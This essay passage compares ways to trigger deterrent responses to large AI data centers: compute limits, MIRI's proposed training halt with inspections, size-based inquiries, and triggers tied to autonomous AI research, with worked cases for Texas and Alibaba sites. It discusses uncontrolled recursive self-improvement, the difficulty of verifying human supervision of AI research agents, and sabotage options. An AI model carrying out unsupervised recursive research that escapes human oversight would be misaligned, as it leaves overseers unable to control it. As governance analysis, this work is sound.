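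The limit has to clear the largest commercial site by a wide margin, because estimates can run high. If estimates of computing capacity were as accurate as Epoch AI's power estimates, a limit would need to be about 1.85 times a site's true size to keep the chance of a false reading down to 1%. With the record doubling every seven months, the time until the next increase is

Months = 7 × log<sub>2</sub>(limit ÷ (1.85 × current record))

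| Limit, as a multiple of Colossus 2 | In H100e | Next increase due after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.95 million | About 3 weeks |
| 4 times | 5.9 million | About 8 months |
| 10 times | 14.75 million | About 17 months |

Known construction plans point to slower growth, which would stretch the eight months to about a year.

Someone would have to approve each increase in the limit. If the threatening state decided alone, it could put a commercial data center in violation by leaving the limit unchanged. Joint approval has the same weakness. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires both the United States and China to consent to lasting changes to a threshold, which makes a low limit hard to loosen. If the same rule applied to a limit that is supposed to rise, either government could block increases while companies kept building.

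An automatic formula, such as four times the largest known commercial site, would avoid that. But it would tie a military threat to one company's latest building, and which site is largest changes often. Epoch AI lists Amazon's New Carlisle, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus among the past record holders. Someone would also have to decide which sites are commercial. If a dominance project passed as commercial, it would raise its own limit as it grew.

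A high limit would miss very large training runs. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run in two years could use around 2.5 million H100e if trends held, less than half of the 5.9 million limit. Better algorithms would also make projects below the limit more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. The limit would also rise about 3.3-fold a year, so the effective computing available to a project just below it could grow about tenfold a year.

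The most damaging objection to the design is that the limit permits more as the danger grows. A defender can reply that a high limit has almost no downside and was never meant to catch everything. That reasonably justifies using the limit as one alarm among several, but not relying on it.

### A low limit inside an agreed halt

MIRI's technical governance team wants everyone to stop frontier AI development, so it does not want to spare frontier AI companies. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities, but they would limit computing instead because abilities are so hard to predict. They also want development to stop before anyone trains a model that could do serious harm, because once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

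The proposed limit of 16 H100e follows from the proposal's limits on training. The proposal would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval above 10<sup>22</sup>. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. An unmonitored cluster of this size could therefore do small jobs but would be poorly suited to a banned training run. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), 16 H100e is about what a well-funded university laboratory has.

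A country that joined would accept several duties:

- Within 120 days, it would move every larger cluster into declared facilities and register the location, type and number of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days.
- It would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval.
- It would accept continuous checks on site, which could include inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic.
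- It would switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.
- It would let American and Chinese inspectors approve each training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations in person.

A commercial campus that met these duties would stay in private hands. The violation would be hiding a cluster or training above the limit. False positives fall partly because inspectors can look inside and partly because the agreement changes what counts as an error. The draft presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a company that did so to improve a shopping assistant would still be a violator.

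The draft also provides ways to catch mistakes before anyone uses force. An accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. Inspectors can demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. Force is a last resort outside emergencies, and a state that uses it must publish its reasons and stop once the threat ends.

These protections are weakest for the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. The two would initially make up the Executive Council, which acts only by consensus, so either could block a challenge inspection on its own territory or a finding that its own attack had been unjustified.

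The economic cost would be high. The ban on training starts slightly below the 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Companies could keep running their existing models but could add only 10<sup>23</sup> operations of further training to each. Nearly all of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, which together have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, would need monitoring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge losses for industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead, and a risk that inspections leak secrets, but they judge all of this better than racing.

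The limit would also have to fall over time. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100e would need to drop to about five after one year and two after the next to give the same protection, and governments would end up monitoring home computers. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for all this does not exist. MIRI suggests starting with limited information sharing, then adding secure communication channels and advance notice of major training runs. The US-China incident channel resembles part of this. MIRI responds to the worry that other countries would race ahead by arguing that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could succeed without every country joining.

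Automated research is a harder problem, and it has grown since the team wrote its draft. In August 2025, the team did not think it obvious that just running existing models could advance superintelligence much. A year later, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development. A halt on training would leave those agents running. The best answer is that the draft bans the research itself, whoever or whatever performs it, and lets inspectors shut down chips they cannot check. But if inspectors could not tell research agents from a customer's coding agents, they would have to shut down much of the commercial service that the agreement was supposed to preserve.

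### Size as a reason to ask

A government could also keep a moderate threshold and respond to clusters that exceed it only by asking about them. This is one way to organize the coordination that Hendrycks and his coauthors want for sparing consumer services. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, adds the political argument that states' ability to agree on AI limits at all may depend on whether they can check each other's compliance.

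The procedure could work as follows:

1. A site passes 100,000 H100e, and the foreign government asks the host who owns the chips and what they are for.
2. The host answers by a deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, allows ten days for a similar request.
3. If the answer conflicts with other evidence, the foreign government asks for an inspection.
4. If the host refuses, the foreign government watches the site more closely and may impose sanctions. It considers force only if it has separate evidence of a dangerous project.

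The filter can use a low threshold because a false positive leads only to a letter or a visit. But at the draft agreement's rate of 20 visits a year, inspectors could not reach all 33 American sites above 100,000 H100e in one year, though they could visit the 11 above 250,000.

The last step matters most, and it would be a mistake to treat refusal itself as grounds for force, as some versions of this design would. In the earlier example, where half of innocent owners also refused, refusal raised the chance that a site was dangerous from 4% to only 7%. Adding the second sign, which appears at 80% of dangerous sites and 10% of routine ones, would raise that chance to 38%. If the sign appeared at only 1% of routine sites, the chance would be 86%. Both figures assume that refusal and the sign are independent. They would not be if the sign were secrecy, because a secretive owner is also likely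 to turn inspectors away.

A fair objection to this design is that a rival can decline to answer or refuse to let inspectors in, leaving the deterrer with the same satellite pictures it had before. The best reply is that a refusal still gives a government grounds for pressure short of sabotage, such as trade restrictions, and that a false answer reveals more than no answer. This reply is stronger for Washington, which can withhold chips from China, than for Beijing.

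### A trigger based on activity

Hendrycks and Khoja would tie the threat to the dangerous activity. If a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation of AI with full autonomy, they write, "disruption would clearly be warranted." Such a project would probably need many chips, so a large campus is a sensible place to look for one, but its size would not justify a response.

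A trigger based on whether people remain in charge of AI research matches the deterrent threat to the danger better than any size threshold can. A company could build a campus of any size to run a chatbot without breaking the rule. A frontier developer could comply by keeping people in charge of its research, without giving up its business. The trigger also would not need revising every time a company finished a building.

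Staying in charge is hard to define, however. Epoch AI's scale distinguishes AI that leads research from AI that does it alone by whether a person supervises. A company could keep one employee who approved every decision without reading it. An outside observer would struggle to tell this employee from a real supervisor, and even an inspector might need weeks of records.

MIRI raises a more serious objection, that there could be very little between acceptable use and disaster. An AI that writes software by itself is a commercial product, while one that can build a cyberweapon capable of disabling a nuclear arsenal could decide a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers a case in which AI systems improving AI speed up its development tenfold. If spies needed three months to confirm this, the project would have made progress that normally takes two and a half years before anyone responded.

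If a recursion took as long as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, even that delay might be tolerable. They add that if drawing the line at recursion proved too late, states could use the inspections and other transparency measures they had built to watch for it to support earlier lines with wider safety margins. This is a good fallback, but it depends on access that no state has yet granted. Until then, a state using an activity trigger would have to rely on spies.

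### The designs side by side

| Design | Routine sites flagged | Likely misses | Cooperation needed | Cost to commerce | After an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit above every commercial site | None, if increases come on time | Most projects, including very large ones | None to announce it, some to raise it credibly | Very low | A late increase exposes a commercial site to attack |
| Low limit inside an agreed halt | Nearly all must register, but few would be violators | Hidden small clusters; research by existing models | Very high | Very high | Explanation and inspection, with force as a last resort |
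| Size as a reason to ask | 33 American and one Chinese at 100,000 H100e | Projects on scattered small sites; convincing lies | Moderate, because the host must answer | Low, mainly paperwork and lost privacy | A needless question or visit |
| Activity, with size as background | Few, if intelligence is good | A recursion that spies find too late | None at first, but much better with access | Low | Sabotage of a legitimate company, and perhaps retaliation |

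A government could combine some of these designs. Asking about large sites would help it find out what they do, and an activity trigger would define which findings were alarming enough to act on. The high limit and the agreed halt would be hard to combine, because the limit has to rise with commercial construction while the halt's threshold has to fall as algorithms improve.

### A one-gigawatt American campus

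Suppose a campus in Texas has a gigawatt of IT power and the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s, roughly what that much power could run with chips as efficient as those at Stargate Abilene. Its owner rents the chips to a bank, a company that makes a coding tool, and a frontier AI developer, and China is deciding whether the campus is a cause for concern.

With a limit of 5.9 million H100e, China would leave the campus alone, and a measurement error large enough to change that is very unlikely. China would also do nothing if the developer took over the whole campus and began a recursion.

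Under the agreed halt, the owner would register every chip and admit inspectors. The bank and the coding company could keep using existing models, but the developer could not train its next one. At half its peak speed, the full campus would pass 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 14 minutes, so occasional visits would be useless and inspectors or sensors would have to stay on site. A mistaken suspicion would probably force the developer to pause a job.

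A filter at 100,000 H100e would flag the campus immediately, and Beijing would ask Washington about it. The tenants' contracts may be secret, but Washington could say how much of the campus each tenant used, and for what kind of work, without naming the tenants. Beijing might doubt the part of the answer about the developer and ask for more evidence. The process would pose little risk to the bank.

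Under an activity trigger, China would leave the campus alone until it had evidence about one tenant, such as a stolen document describing unsupervised research agents. Among the possible responses, *Superintelligence Strategy* lists attacks on cooling systems and power plants, which would cut off all three tenants. Corrupting the developer's model during training would be more likely to spare the other two.

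### A Chinese site of about 170 megawatts

Suppose the US government is looking at Alibaba's Zhangbei campus, which has 169 megawatts of IT power. Globaia, a website that carries a copy of Epoch AI's data, lists about 213,000 Nvidia H20 chips there in January 2026. Those chips amount to 32,000 H100e, but the campus would have about 205,000 H100e if it used B200s instead.

The uncertainty doesn't affect a limit of 5.9 million H100e, which is far above either figure. But a limit that high also wouldn't alert Washington if China used the site for a dangerous project.

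The agreed halt would cover the site whichever chips it has, because even 32,000 H100e is 2,000 times the limit. The register would show which chips are there, since China would have to list their type and number and inspectors could check. The site would still need monitoring if it had the weaker chips, because at half of peak speed they could complete a forbidden training run in about nine hours.

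A filter set at 100,000 H100e would flag the campus only if Washington guessed the wrong chips, whereas one set at 150 megawatts would flag it either way. Power is the better unit for this filter because Washington can ask about the chips afterward. Huawei's Horinger campus has almost the same power and 81,000 H100e, so Washington would ask the same question there.

With an activity trigger, Washington would need evidence of what Alibaba's agents were doing. The low estimate of computing power would be weak reassurance, because nobody knows how little computing power a recursion could run on.
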